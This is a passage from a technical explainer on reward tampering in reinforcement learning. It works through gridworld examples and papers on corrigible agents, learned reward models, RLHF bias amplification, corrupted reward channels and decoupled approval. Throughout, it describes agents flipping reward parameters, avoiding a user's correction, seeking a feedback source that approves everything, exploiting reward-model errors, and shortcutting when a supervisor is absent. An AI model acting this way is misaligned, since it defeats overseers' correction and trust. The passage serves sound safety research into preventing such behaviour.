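The designer may have made a mistake, as in the 2021 grid, where the reward function at first favours rocks. Suppose the parameters start at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, then change to the intended +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks if the agent crosses the tile that represents the user. Under the initial parameters, the best outcome is to gather three rocks and no diamond, for a total reward of 3. If the agent crosses the user's tile first, it will then gather only the diamond, which the initial parameters score at −1. A TI-considering agent foresees this and walks around the user if it can. The causal influence diagram shows this incentive as the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, in which the first action affects the next reward parameter, which affects the next action and, through it, the later state and reward.

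A TI-ignoring agent expects to end up with three rocks by either route, so it neither obstructs the user's correction nor seeks it out. It takes the shortest way to the rocks. If that way crosses the user's tile, the agent receives the correction and goes for the diamond instead. Otherwise, it gathers the rocks without meeting the user.

When the reward function is correct but could be changed by accident, the TI-considering agent does better instead. If a parameter tile lies in the corridor that leads to the diamond, this agent detours around it to keep its parameters intact. The TI-ignoring agent walks over the tile whenever that saves a step, and then starts gathering rocks. The ignorant agent of 2016 is even more careless because it disregards changes to its entire policy, so it wouldn't avoid a modification that damaged its own circuitry.

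This explains why the papers seem to disagree. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues concluded that self-modification is harmless only for agents that anticipate its consequences, which favours the realistic agent. By 2019, Everitt and Hutter presented the TI-ignoring design as a solution in its own right. The 2016 paper measures performance by the initial utility function and assumes that this function expresses what the designer wants. If it doesn't, an agent that protects the function also preserves the mistake. The paper acknowledges this problem and two related ones. A realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns has a reason to stop learning. It may also have a reason to remove any built-in tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers the utility it expects.

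Everitt and Hutter say that an agent generally needs to recognize which changes come from the user in order to accept the user's corrections while protecting against accidents and attackers. This is easy on the grid, because the user has a tile, but harder for a computer that receives a new settings file over a network.

Accepting changes is also only part of being corrigible, which means cooperating with attempts at correction. Everitt and Hutter call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent an update. A strongly corrigible agent also has incentives to keep the user able to make updates, for example by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid changes that are hard to reverse and that the user might later object to. TI-ignoring agents are weakly corrigible but may lack both of these incentives.

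Everitt and Hutter imagine such an agent with a reward function that counts diamonds. The agent can press a button that starts a diamond-making process which is very hard to stop. It can predict that the user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change the reward function after that. It starts the process anyway, because its current function rewards every further diamond. When the user changes the function, the agent accepts the change, but the process keeps running.

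### Private, uninformative and state-based reward functions

Even a TI-ignoring agent can have a reason to change its reward function if the change affects something that its current function rewards. The 2021 revision rules this out by assuming that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based.

A reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose a trader on the grid can read the parameter tiles and puts two extra diamonds in the goal area for any agent whose rock parameter is +1. A TI-ignoring agent with parameters (+1, −1) expects three diamonds if it flips the rock parameter and one if it doesn't, so it flips it. It then gathers the rocks too, so the final state is worth 3 − 3 = 0 by the original parameters. A TI-considering agent predicts this and leaves the parameter alone. But if the trader offered five extra diamonds, the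 TI-considering agent would expect 6 − 3 = 3 and flip the parameter, so both agents need the assumption that the reward function is private.

The reward function is uninformative if its parameter carries no information about how the state will change. This condition can fail when an agent has no memory of its own. Suppose one of two corridors to the diamond is blocked. The agent tries the first, finds it blocked, and returns to the junction, where everything looks as it did before. If it flips the tile that sets the rock parameter on the way back, the tile can record that the first corridor is closed. A plan that uses this record reliably reaches the diamond, so the agent prefers it under its current reward function. Yet once the agent has flipped the tile, it chooses its actions according to the changed reward function.

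The assumption matters most for the TI-ignoring agent, because its only advantage is that it has no reason to influence its later reward function. A designer can often make the assumption hold by giving the agent a proper memory, or by having the planner simulate later decisions that do not depend on the parameter. The TI-considering agent already has a reason to control its later reward function, and an informative parameter gives it another.

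Finally, the function is state-based if the answer to a query depends on the simulated proper state and not on the simulated parameter. A query program that reads its weights from the simulated settings file breaks this assumption. A penalty meant to discourage tampering can break it too. Suppose a designer subtracts 5 from the score of any future in which the reward parameter has changed. On the grid with the faulty initial function, a TI-ignoring agent would then score the route past the user at 3 − 5 = −2 and the route around the user at 3, so the penalty would give it a reason to avoid correction.

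Both designs need this assumption. Without it, even the TI-considering agent, which is supposed to be motivated only to preserve its current reward function, could have a reason to change its reward parameter to gain the score attached to the change. The 2016 paper makes a similar assumption and argues against penalizing self-modification for other reasons. Some self-modifications are useful, and it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only those. The theorem about realistic agents also shows that such a penalty isn't needed to prevent harmful modifications.

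### Why query access is necessary but not sufficient

The planner uses query access in step 3, and received rewards cannot replace it. If an agent carried out the plan to flip the rock parameter and gather everything, it would receive a reward of 4, not the score of −2 it needs to reject the plan. It could perhaps infer the right score from rewards it received before any tampering, but it would have to know which rewards those were and guess correctly about states it hadn't visited.

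However, an agent with query access can still tamper. Given the formula for R(S; Θ), it can calculate both the 4 and the −2, and the designer's choice of objective determines which one guides its actions. The TI-considering planner has to evaluate the function under every parameter, so it already has everything a standard planner would need. Changing Θ_k to Θ_t in its objective would make it tamper.

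The agent also needs a model of the environment good enough to simulate the consequences of its plans, and it must represent imagined states in a form that the reward function accepts as input. Everitt and Hutter suggest training the function on the agent's representation of the world or defining it in terms of the agent's observations. Even if the agent has all of this and the three assumptions hold, the argument covers only changes to the reward function. If the function rewards rocks, an agent that faithfully scores futures with it will fill the goal area with rocks.

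### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues took the movable reward words in their blog post's grid from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which words on the board set the rules. The agent they tested there had one value function for diamonds and one for rocks. It was model-free, meaning it learned from experience which actions lead to good results without simulating the future, and it did not follow the five-step procedure. It began by pursuing diamonds but could switch to rocks if it accidentally pushed the reward word, which makes it a current-reward-function agent rather than one that keeps its initial function.

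The standard agent collected more reward but gathered diamonds less well. This matches the worked example, where the standard planner receives 4 and the other agent receives 1, but the original reward function would score their results at −2 and 1, respectively. A developer who tracked only the reward collected in training would have picked the agent that tampers.

The model-free agent never evaluates imagined states, so it doesn't use full query access. It needs the number of rocks and diamonds in each state it visits, regardless of how the reward words are set at the time. Visiting a state after tampering therefore doesn't corrupt what the agent learns, because moving a reward word doesn't change the counts. The counterfactual method for reward machines works similarly, reusing each real experience to learn about every internal state of the machine. The model-free agent needs reward information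 for fewer states than the planner does, but for more reward functions.

Keeping a separate value function for each object works here because the wording selects one object at a time. The method would not carry over directly to the original grid, where the reward is diamonds minus rocks. With one diamond and three rocks, the maximum value is 1 for diamonds and 3 for rocks. Subtracting them gives −2, although the best plan is worth 1. The two values are based on different behaviour, since an agent maximizing diamonds minus rocks would not gather every rock. The designer could instead train one value function for each of the four parameter settings, but the number of settings grows quickly with the number of parameters.

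Everitt and colleagues expect that most model-based algorithms could be adapted fairly easily to optimize the current reward function, and that model-free ones may be harder to adapt. In their experiment, the changed objective worked in a learning agent as well as in theory, though only in a single small environment.

### How learning algorithms treat later decisions

A model-free agent contains no explicit prediction of its later decisions, so whether it is TI-considering or TI-ignoring depends on how it learns. Everitt and Hutter suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents and SARSA, another standard algorithm, TI-considering ones. After taking an action, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the two algorithms move their estimate of the action's value towards different targets:

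- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all possible next actions a′
- SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action that the agent actually takes

Suppose both algorithms learn values under the original parameters (+1, −1), with no discounting, and the agent has just flipped the rock parameter. Under the original parameters, its best course is to gather only the diamond, so Q-learning gives the flip a value of 1, the same as leaving the parameter alone. But the agent actually gathers everything, because it now chooses actions using the flipped parameter. SARSA's value for the flip reflects this behavior and is −2. Q-learning and SARSA therefore give the same scores as the TI-ignoring and TI-considering planners, respectively, without simulating anything.

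This requires the reward r in both formulas to come from the original parameters. If the algorithms instead use the rewards the agent receives on the grid, both learn that flipping the parameter leads to a reward of 4 and produce agents that tamper. The choice between Q-learning and SARSA affects how an agent treats correction and accidents, but with either algorithm the agent needs access to the reward function to avoid tampering.

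Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt studied a closely related question in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), where something outside the agent, such as a human supervisor, can replace its chosen action with another. They found that some common learning algorithms ignore these replacements, while others try to varying degrees to avoid the ones that reduce reward. A developer who picks an algorithm for its speed or stability may therefore unintentionally determine whether the agent learns to get around its supervisor. Everitt and Hutter warn of a similar accident with TI-ignoring agents, which plan as if their later decisions will serve their current reward function. This assumption is false whenever the function changes, so an algorithm that learns accurately from experience may correct it and produce an agent that resists such changes.

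## When the reward function has to be learned

The reward function on the grid is a short formula. Nobody has written such a formula for a helpful answer or a tidy room, so designers train a model to produce the reward instead. An agent can still plan with this kind of reward function, because it can run the model on imagined states. But two kinds of trained model take in a state and return a number, and only one of them can serve as the current reward function.

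A reward predictor is trained on the states the agent has visited and the rewards it received there. A reward model is trained on people's judgements, such as which of two outcomes they prefer. The two may be identical neural networks, and both can estimate rewards for states the agent has never visited. The difference in training labels matters once the agent has flipped the rock tile. The predictor's new labels then come from the flipped reward function, but a person who looks at a goal area full of rocks can still dislike it.

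### How a predictor comes to favour tampering

On the grid with one diamond and three rocks, the plan to flip the rock parameter and gather everything scores −2 under the current reward function, although the agent would receive 4 for carrying it out.

Suppose an agent with a reward predictor has never touched a parameter tile. All its records fit the formula "diamonds minus rocks", so it predicts 1 − 3 = −2 for the tampering plan and leaves the tile alone. Then it steps on the rock tile by accident, pushes one rock into the goal area and receives +1, whereas a single rock gave −1 in earlier records. No formula based only on rocks and diamonds fits both results, but "diamonds plus tile setting times rocks" does, and it gives 1 + 3 = 4 for the tampering plan.

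If the agent is unsure which formula is right and gives probability q to the one that includes the tile, it expects

4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2

from tampering. It expects 1 from gathering only the diamond under either formula, so it prefers to tamper once q exceeds one half. A single clear record can push q close to 1. The agent may not even need that record, since it could reach the same conclusion by reading the documentation of the reward program.

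Everitt and Hutter point out that many model-based agents learn to predict rewards in this way, so planning with a model does not by itself protect against reward tampering.

Hiding the tile from the predictor doesn't fix this. Suppose the predictor's only input is the goal area, and a share p of its records of single rocks were made after a flip. The best-fitting value per rock is then 2p − 1, so the predictor scores "gather everything" at 1 + 3(2p − 1) = 6p − 2. When p passes one half, the agent prefers to gather the rocks whether or not the tile is flipped, so it has no reason to touch the tile, but it has learned the wrong task.

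A reward model avoids the problem if people judge the goal area itself. Designers usually train it on comparisons, assuming that a person prefers outcome A to outcome B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score the model should learn. If somebody's scores are 1 for the lone diamond and −2 for the diamond with three rocks, the difference is 3 and the person picks the lone diamond about 95% of the time. Flipping the tile doesn't change these answers, so a model that fits them keeps the difference at 3. The comparisons determine only differences between scores, but a planner choosing among plans of equal length needs nothing more.

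### Filtering out tampered rewards

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to get the same protection from received rewards, without human judgements. Their method keeps a predictor from learning that tampering pays by rejecting the experiences that would teach it. It works with any off-policy learner that estimates values, meaning an algorithm that stores past transitions in a buffer and keeps learning from them. When a new transition arrives, the agent does the following:

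1. It compares the received reward with its predictor's estimate. If the two nearly agree, it stores the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without.
3. It simulates the behaviour of both copies from the start of the task, and scores them with its present reward predictor and value estimates, which stay frozen during the comparison.
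4. It stores the transition only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the transition and resets the environment.

Their version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid has a switch that changes the received reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An agent that has learned that rocks are worth −1 flips the switch, pushes in a rock and detects that the reward differs from its prediction. A copy of the agent trained on this transition pursues rocks, which the frozen predictor still scores at −1 each. The agent therefore discards the transition, so its predictor never comes to score tampering above not tampering.

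Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with 10 random seeds each. They gave each robot task a way to collect spurious reward. For example, a robot arm received +50 for holding its tip in a small hidden region for 15 consecutive steps. In all seven tasks, the ordinary learner exploited the flaw, while the modified learner performed about as well at the intended task as an agent trained directly on the true reward. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

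The method needs an initial set of transitions free of hacking, and without one it did no better than the ordinary learner. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected these transitions in a version of each environment without the opportunity to hack, which required knowing what that opportunity was. On the simplest grid, 300 steps of this training were enough for every seed. For the robots, they used random movements, which were unlikely to trigger the hidden rewards. The comparison also requires a model of how the world responds to actions. They used the true dynamics in all but one experiment, where a learned model worked equally well.

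They also prove a guarantee. If the agent's scores for both copies are within ε of their true value, it will reject any transition that would lower true performance by more than 2ε, and will never reject one that would raise it by more than 2ε. When the simulation is exact, ε is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q,

where n is the number of simulated steps, γ the discount factor, and ε_R and ε_Q the largest errors of the reward predictor and the value estimates. With their usual gridworld settings, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this comes to about 15.7 ε_R + 0.21 ε_Q. A reward error of 0.1 would then leave losses of up to about 3 uncovered, even with perfect value estimates. Opryshko and colleagues expect the actual margin to be smaller, because both copies share most of the errors. A more basic difficulty is that ε_R is the largest error over all states, including tampered ones, and the clean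 data contains no tampered states. The guarantee thus assumes that the predictor generalizes correctly to them.

One of their control experiments suggests that the clean data accounted for most of the method's success. They trained the reward predictor on this data, froze it permanently, and let the agent learn from all transitions using its rewards. This much simpler agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. It failed badly in a task called Absent Supervisor, where the agent can take a shortcut through a cell that reduces its reward only when a supervisor is present. In the safe version, the supervisor was always present. A fixed function that the agent can query therefore seems to be enough when the clean data covers what matters.

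Filtering also makes legitimate correction harder. Suppose the agent had wrongly learned from its initial data that rocks are good, and the designer then changed the reward for rocks to −1. A copy of the agent trained on the corrected reward would avoid rocks, so the old predictor would score it lower and the agent would probably discard the correction. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences. Their agent resembles a TI-considering one here, because it uses its current values to judge what it might learn.

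### Updating the reward model during use

Designers who train a reward model on human judgements usually want it to keep learning, since the agent will try things that nobody anticipated. Everitt and Hutter write the reward parameter at time t as

Θ_t = RM(D₁, …, D_t),

where D₁, …, D_t is the feedback received so far and RM is the procedure that fits a reward function to it. The agent can query the function given by Θ_t, but its actions may affect the feedback that determines Θ_{t+1}.

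The learned-reward version of the grid adds two characters, an expert who says truthfully what the user wants and a fool who approves of everything. The reward model treats both as truthful. In a simplified numerical example, the expert has just said that the user wants diamonds, and the agent has two actions left. An attempt to get a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, so two attempts yield an average reward of 0.5. The agent could instead ask the fool, who in this example always says "rock", and then collect a rock, which never fails. An agent that maximizes received reward asks the fool, because the rock then yields a reward of 1. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its reward function will not change, so it scores the same plan with the function learned from the expert. Under that function the plan yields 0, so the agent tries for diamonds.

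A TI-considering agent, which foresees that later feedback will change what it does, would also avoid the fool here. But if it hasn't yet learned what the user wants, it avoids the expert for the same reason. Everitt and Hutter describe a variant in which both characters chase the agent. At first the agent runs from both. Once one of them catches it and changes its reward function, it flees only from the other.

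When the reward function is written by hand, an agent that protects it against accidents has some merit. Everitt and Hutter find the choice of agent much easier when the reward function is a learned model, because designers expect the first version to be wrong and collect feedback to replace it. They therefore prefer the TI-ignoring agent, which has no incentive to block or steer feedback.

On the grid, though, this agent wanders until it happens to meet one of the two characters, so the designer has to make it much more likely to meet the expert. The agent also has no incentive to keep the user able to give feedback. Everitt and Hutter therefore conclude that training the reward model must take priority over improving the policy, so that the model always gives a low score to plans that would take control away from the user. This is demanding because the model has to score those plans correctly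 before the agent carries one out, after which nobody could correct the model.

### Alignment tampering

Feedback can also go wrong when the system has no incentive to influence it. Developers commonly adapt language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several responses to each prompt, people say which they prefer, and a reward model learns from these preferences. Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores more highly. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies a weakness in this procedure. The model being trained writes the responses that people compare, and each comparison records which response they preferred but not why.

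Hahm and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, to link the quality of its responses to something irrelevant, whether they mentioned "AI". When a prompt contained "can you", the model gave a good response that mentioned "AI" about half the time and a poor one that didn't the other half. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, standing in for human judges, then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers made a training pair from the best and worst response to each prompt. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. A survey of human judges gave similar figures, 36.1% and 1.3%.

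When two responses had much the same content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" 77% of the time. Further training with either of two standard methods then raised the share of responses that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%. Nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and talk of self-preservation, also grew when Hahm and colleagues used the reward model to select among responses.

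The known remedies that limit the bias also limit how much the responses improve. After five rounds of collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model, the bias grew much more slowly, but so did the quality of the responses. Two reward models designed to resist irrelevant features kept the share of biased responses to at most 59% and 67%, but both lost much of the improvement in quality. A third, which averages the weights of several reward models, allowed the share to reach 100%.

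Everitt and Hutter describe feedback tampering as an agent influencing feedback because this will raise its reward. The language model in this experiment produces text in which quality and bias go together, without planning to influence anything, and the training procedure cannot separate the two. Hahm and colleagues similarly say that the manipulation reinforces an unwanted behaviour rather than serving to maximize reward. "Tampering" is arguably a misleading name, since the researchers created the link between quality and bias themselves and leave open whether ordinary training would produce one.

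The result still matters for agents that plan with a queried reward model. Such an agent has no reason to change its reward function, but here the function already rewards the wrong thing when the agent first queries it. The bias also doesn't have to be common in the data. When Hahm and colleagues mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, a 5% share was enough to produce an effect comparable to that of the fully biased data.

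### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Even a reward model with no particular bias will be wrong about some states, and query access makes those errors easier to find. A planner that can query the model can score a million imagined states and pursue the one with the highest score, whereas an agent that learns only from the rewards it receives has to visit a state before it can exploit an error there.

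Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 plans correctly but wrongly gives the highest score to the remaining one, a terrible plan. An agent that picks a plan at random chooses a terrible one 0.1% of the time. If it draws 16 plans at random and takes the one with the highest score, the probability rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. With 1,000 draws it is 63%, and an agent that scores every plan always chooses a terrible one. The model's average accuracy is 99.9% in every case, but the agent needs the model to be right about the plan it ranks highest, and the more plans the agent compares, the more likely the model is to be wrong about that one.

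Learned reward functions are less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. When researchers adjust an image step by step to maximize a classifier's score for "dog", the result usually doesn't look like a dog. Most possible images are unlike anything in the training data, and there are so many of them that the classifier is likely to score some higher than any real photograph. A capable agent that could read its reward model's weights might search for high-scoring inputs in the same way, then look for actions that produce them.

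Opryshko and colleagues saw something similar in a control experiment with a frozen reward predictor. In one of the 10 runs with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent raised its predicted return far above what it could have achieved, while its performance on the intended task collapsed. Because this happened in only one run, the effect on average performance was not statistically significant. The agent exploited the predictor through ordinary learning, without searching over imagined states. A planner does search over them, so it might exploit the predictor more readily.

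A common way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which draws n candidate outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. It is a mild form of search, because it can make any particular output at most n times as likely as before. Hahm and colleagues used it with up to 16 candidates. When the language model linked quality and bias for all prompts, the share of biased responses rose from 45% with one candidate to 82% with four and 97% with 16. Choosing a biased response whenever one was available would have given 91% with four candidates. In their main best-of-n experiment, GPT-4.1's ratings of the responses rose along with the bias, so the selection amplified an unwanted trait without making the responses worse overall.

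This also explains why an unbiased reward model did not prevent the effect. Hahm and colleagues repeated the selection with four independently developed reward models, all of which preferred responses without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. The share of biased responses still rose because those responses were better.

The usual remedy for errors in a reward model is to keep collecting feedback, so that people can correct each exploit as it appears. This works if the agent finds exploits by trial and error and does limited damage in the process. But a planner can find an exploit in simulation, and people may first see it when the agent carries it out, which is too late to correct it if the damage is irreversible.

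Designers can also limit the agent's search for high reward. They can subtract a penalty for outcomes unlike those in the training data, although this also penalizes some desirable outcomes that are new. They can train several reward models and have the agent use the lowest estimate, which helps only where the models disagree. Or they can penalize the agent for moving away from a policy they already trust, as developers of language models commonly do.

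The last option can fail when the intended behaviour is far from the trusted policy. Opryshko and colleagues checked whether the policy trained on the true reward would rank above both the trusted policy and the hacking policy under any penalty weight. In rocks and diamonds, no weight worked in any of the 10 seeds. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable weight existed in 40% to 100% of seeds, depending on how they constructed the policies and measured the distance between them.

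### Costly and hidden rewards

Correcting a reward model requires observing true rewards, which may be expensive or sometimes impossible. In active reinforcement learning, the agent incurs a cost c each time it observes its reward. Every reward counts towards the agent's total, whether or not the agent observes it.

Suppose the agent will play the grid N times. It knows that the diamond is worth +1 but considers +1 and −1 equally likely for each rock. Gathering only the diamond gives 1. Gathering everything gives 4 or −2, which also averages 1. If the agent gathers everything in the first round and gives up c reward to see the result, it will know what rocks are worth. In every later round it can then gather everything for 4 if rocks are good, or only the diamond for 1 if they are bad, for an average of 2.5. Looking in the first round is therefore worthwhile if 1.5 × (N − 1) exceeds c. Looking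 in the last round is never worthwhile, because the information can't improve any later decision.

In a monitored Markov decision process, something separate from the task, such as a camera or a supervisor, determines whether the agent sees its reward. Rewards it doesn't see still count toward its total. If the monitor never shows the reward when there are rocks in the goal area, the agent can never learn from experience whether rocks are worth +1 or −1. Gathering only the diamond earns 3 less than the best plan if rocks are good, and gathering everything earns 3 less if they are bad. An agent that maximizes its worst-case total gathers only the diamond, which earns 1 in either case.

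An agent that recorded unseen rewards as zero would learn to take penalized actions when it couldn't see the penalty. An ordinary learner behaves similarly in the Absent Supervisor environment, taking the shortcut when the supervisor is absent, but there the penalty applies only when the supervisor is present.

Query access would solve both problems. Without it, once the agent has flipped the rock tile, even a reward it chooses to observe comes from the tampered function.

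## Feedback on actions the agent did not take

If nobody can give the agent a reward program to query, a supervisor may still be able to answer its questions. But the answers reach the agent through the same world it acts in, so it may be able to change them on the way, or change the supervisor's mind. Several designs limit this danger with decoupled feedback, which is feedback about a state the agent is not in or an action it has not just taken. Unlike a current-reward-function agent, these designs don't need an answer for every state of every simulated plan, but they do rely on assumptions about which answers the agent can corrupt.

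### What an agent can learn from its own rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe the problem as a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. It has a true reward function R, which plays the part of the intended reward function, and a corruption function C_s for each state s. In state s, the agent observes only

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

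All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. In the kitchen the sensor works, so the observed and true rewards are equal. The model covers tampering, reward gaming and sensor faults because it specifies where the two rewards differ but not why.

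An agent's regret is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Suppose that any true reward function can occur together with any corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy π then satisfies

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function turns x into C_s(1 − x). The agent then observes C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)), as in the original environment, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. Suppose the robot observes 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and either both observations are right or both are reversed. A robot that always stays in the shower loses 1 per step if the observations are reversed, while one that divides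 its time equally loses ½ per step in either case. No other policy has a better worst case.

This result is unsurprising because unlimited corruption removes any connection between what the agent observes and what the designer wants. A second theorem is more troubling because it holds even in very favourable environments, where the agent can reach every state and stay there for any length of time, high rewards are common, and as few as two states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that knows about the corruption and maximizes its best estimate of the true reward. For any number n of states that might be corrupt, they construct a class of environments in which both agents can lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, which is 0.99 out of a possible 1 when n is 100.

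The better-informed agent explores every state and then settles on the one that looks best given its prior beliefs. The theorem excludes unusual priors under which no single state looks best. But the class contains another environment that produces the same observations, in which the chosen state has the lowest true reward and some other state has the highest. Knowing that corruption exists doesn't help the agent find it, because each state is the only source of information about its own reward, and nothing else the agent observes can contradict a falsely high one.

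### Checking a state from elsewhere

To remove this obstacle, Everitt and colleagues let the agent learn about one state while it is in another. An agent in state s receives a pair (s′, R̂_s(s′)), where s′ is a randomly drawn state and R̂_s(s′) is the reward of s′ as observed from s. The second entry is blank if s gives no information about s′. A state s is corrupt if any of the rewards observed from it are wrong.

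Suppose that at most q states are corrupt and that the agent can always get from any state to any other. It can then learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time, provided that each state s′ meets one of two conditions:

- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from at least one state that the designer knows to be safe.
- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

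Under the second condition, the agent takes a majority vote of the observations, which is correct because at most q of them can be wrong. The agent that maximizes its estimate of the true reward failed badly before, but Everitt and colleagues also prove that its average regret now shrinks to zero.

Their example has two states, s₁ and s₂, with true rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. The true rewards could be (0, 1), or (0, 0) if s₂ is corrupt, or (1, 1) if s₁ is. The agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. An agent with decoupled feedback observes both rewards from each state. If it observes (0, 1) from both, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other pair would mean that both states were corrupt. Two states are enough here because the observations from them match. If they had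 differed, the agent couldn't have known which were correct and would have needed observations from a third state. This is why the general condition requires observations from more than 2q states.

The theorem shows that learning is possible but does not guarantee that it is quick. In the proof, the agent moves at random, and the bound on the expected time is 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states and D is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart. With 10 states, 4 actions and D = 5, the bound is about 21 billion steps.

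The majority vote also works only if corruption is limited to a few places, as when a robot's sensor fails in the shower. But tampering often has lasting effects. On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, suppose the answers to the agent's questions depend on how the two parameter tiles are set when it asks. Only one of the four settings is correct, so three quarters of the states are corrupt, and the correct answers can never win the vote. The designer then needs a safe state, such as one where the tiles don't affect the answers, and could have the agent ask all its questions there. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest that a supervisor evaluate situations carefully while the agent is back in the lab.

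In this design, the agent doesn't have to choose its questions, as long as every state comes up eventually. People could answer the questions directly, or the agent could learn from stories that describe situations and what people thought of them. But every answer from a sound state must be correct. If a supervisor misjudged a situation the same way every time, the wrong answer would win any vote, and the assumption that only a few states are unsound doesn't cover such errors.

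Where the agent can get only its own rewards, Everitt and colleagues suggest making it less single-minded. A quantilizing agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the highest. In the favourable environments described above, with a well-chosen threshold, its average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

This is about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt, and 0.53 if 10% are. On the grid, where three quarters of the states are corrupt, it would be 0.98, which guarantees very little.

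### Asking about imagined behaviour

When chance decides which state the agent learns about, many of the answers will be of little use. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use an algorithm that composes its own questions. Their method is called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. A person labels imagined behaviour, and a reward model learns from the labels before any agent is let loose on the task:

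1. An agent acts at random in a training environment. From the record, a generative model learns which starting states are likely and how the environment responds to actions.
2. The algorithm searches this model for a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, that is worth asking about.
3. The person labels each transition in the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Several neural networks train on the labels, and their average prediction serves as the reward model. The algorithm then returns to step 2.
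5. Once the person is satisfied with the reward model, an agent plans with it.

In step 2, the algorithm looks for the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood under the generative model and J(τ) measures how useful a label would be. The algorithm uses four versions of J in turn. One favours trajectories on which the networks disagree, and another favours trajectories unlike those the person has already labelled. The other two favour trajectories with a very high or a very low predicted reward. The weight λ keeps the result realistic. At zero, the person may be unable to make sense of what they see, while a large weight confines the questions to ordinary behaviour.

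A planner becomes dangerous when it searches for high predicted rewards using a reward model that contains errors. ReQueST uses the same search to find those errors early. Suppose the reward model on the grid was trained without any examples of rocks in the goal area and wrongly gives rocks a high score. The search will produce an imagined goal area full of rocks, the person will label it as bad, and the model can learn from that label before the agent moves anything.

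Reddy and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, a two-dimensional navigation task and a car racing game played from images. They report that it performed at least twice as well as methods adapted from earlier work. In the navigation task, the reward model learned to recognize every unsafe state and the resulting agent never entered one. The comparison methods didn't learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. In all three domains, however, a program supplied the labels in place of a human user, so the results don't show how well people would judge synthetic trajectories.

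For ReQueST, the person must be able to correctly label any transition that the generative model can produce, taking into account any tampering it shows. The model must also be able to depict tampering. If random actions never led to the reward program during step 1, the model will not be able to predict what happens when an agent edits that program, and nobody will be asked about such edits.

### Rating one action while taking another

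Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, ask the supervisor about actions the agent might choose in its current state. In each state s, the agent's policy independently draws two actions. The agent takes the first, a, and the supervisor rates the second, called the query k. The agent doesn't take k unless the two draws happen to be the same. The rating δ(s, k), called approval, expresses how good it would be to take k in s, including all later consequences. Since the supervisor has already considered the future, the agent only has to maximize the approval it expects at the current step.

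In a simpler arrangement, the agent would propose each action, wait for a rating, and then act. An action couldn't corrupt its own rating, because the rating would come first, but the supervisor would have to keep up with the agent at every step. Independently drawing one action to take and another to be rated gives similar protection and lets the supervisor answer later.

The learning rule is a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy's parameters θ so that highly rated actions become more likely:

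θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π_θ(k | s).

Here α is the step size, d̃ is the rating the agent receives, and the gradient points in the direction that makes the query k more probable. Ordinary approval learning uses the same rule with k = a.

Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount. The action a leads to a next state s′, and the agent receives d̃ = δ(s, k) + c_s′, where c_s′ doesn't depend on the query. The average update is then

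E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π_θ(k | s)] + E[c_s′] × E[∇ log π_θ(k | s)].

The second term splits into a product because a and k are independent. The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so changes in them cancel out. This leaves only the first term, which is the update the agent would make without corruption.

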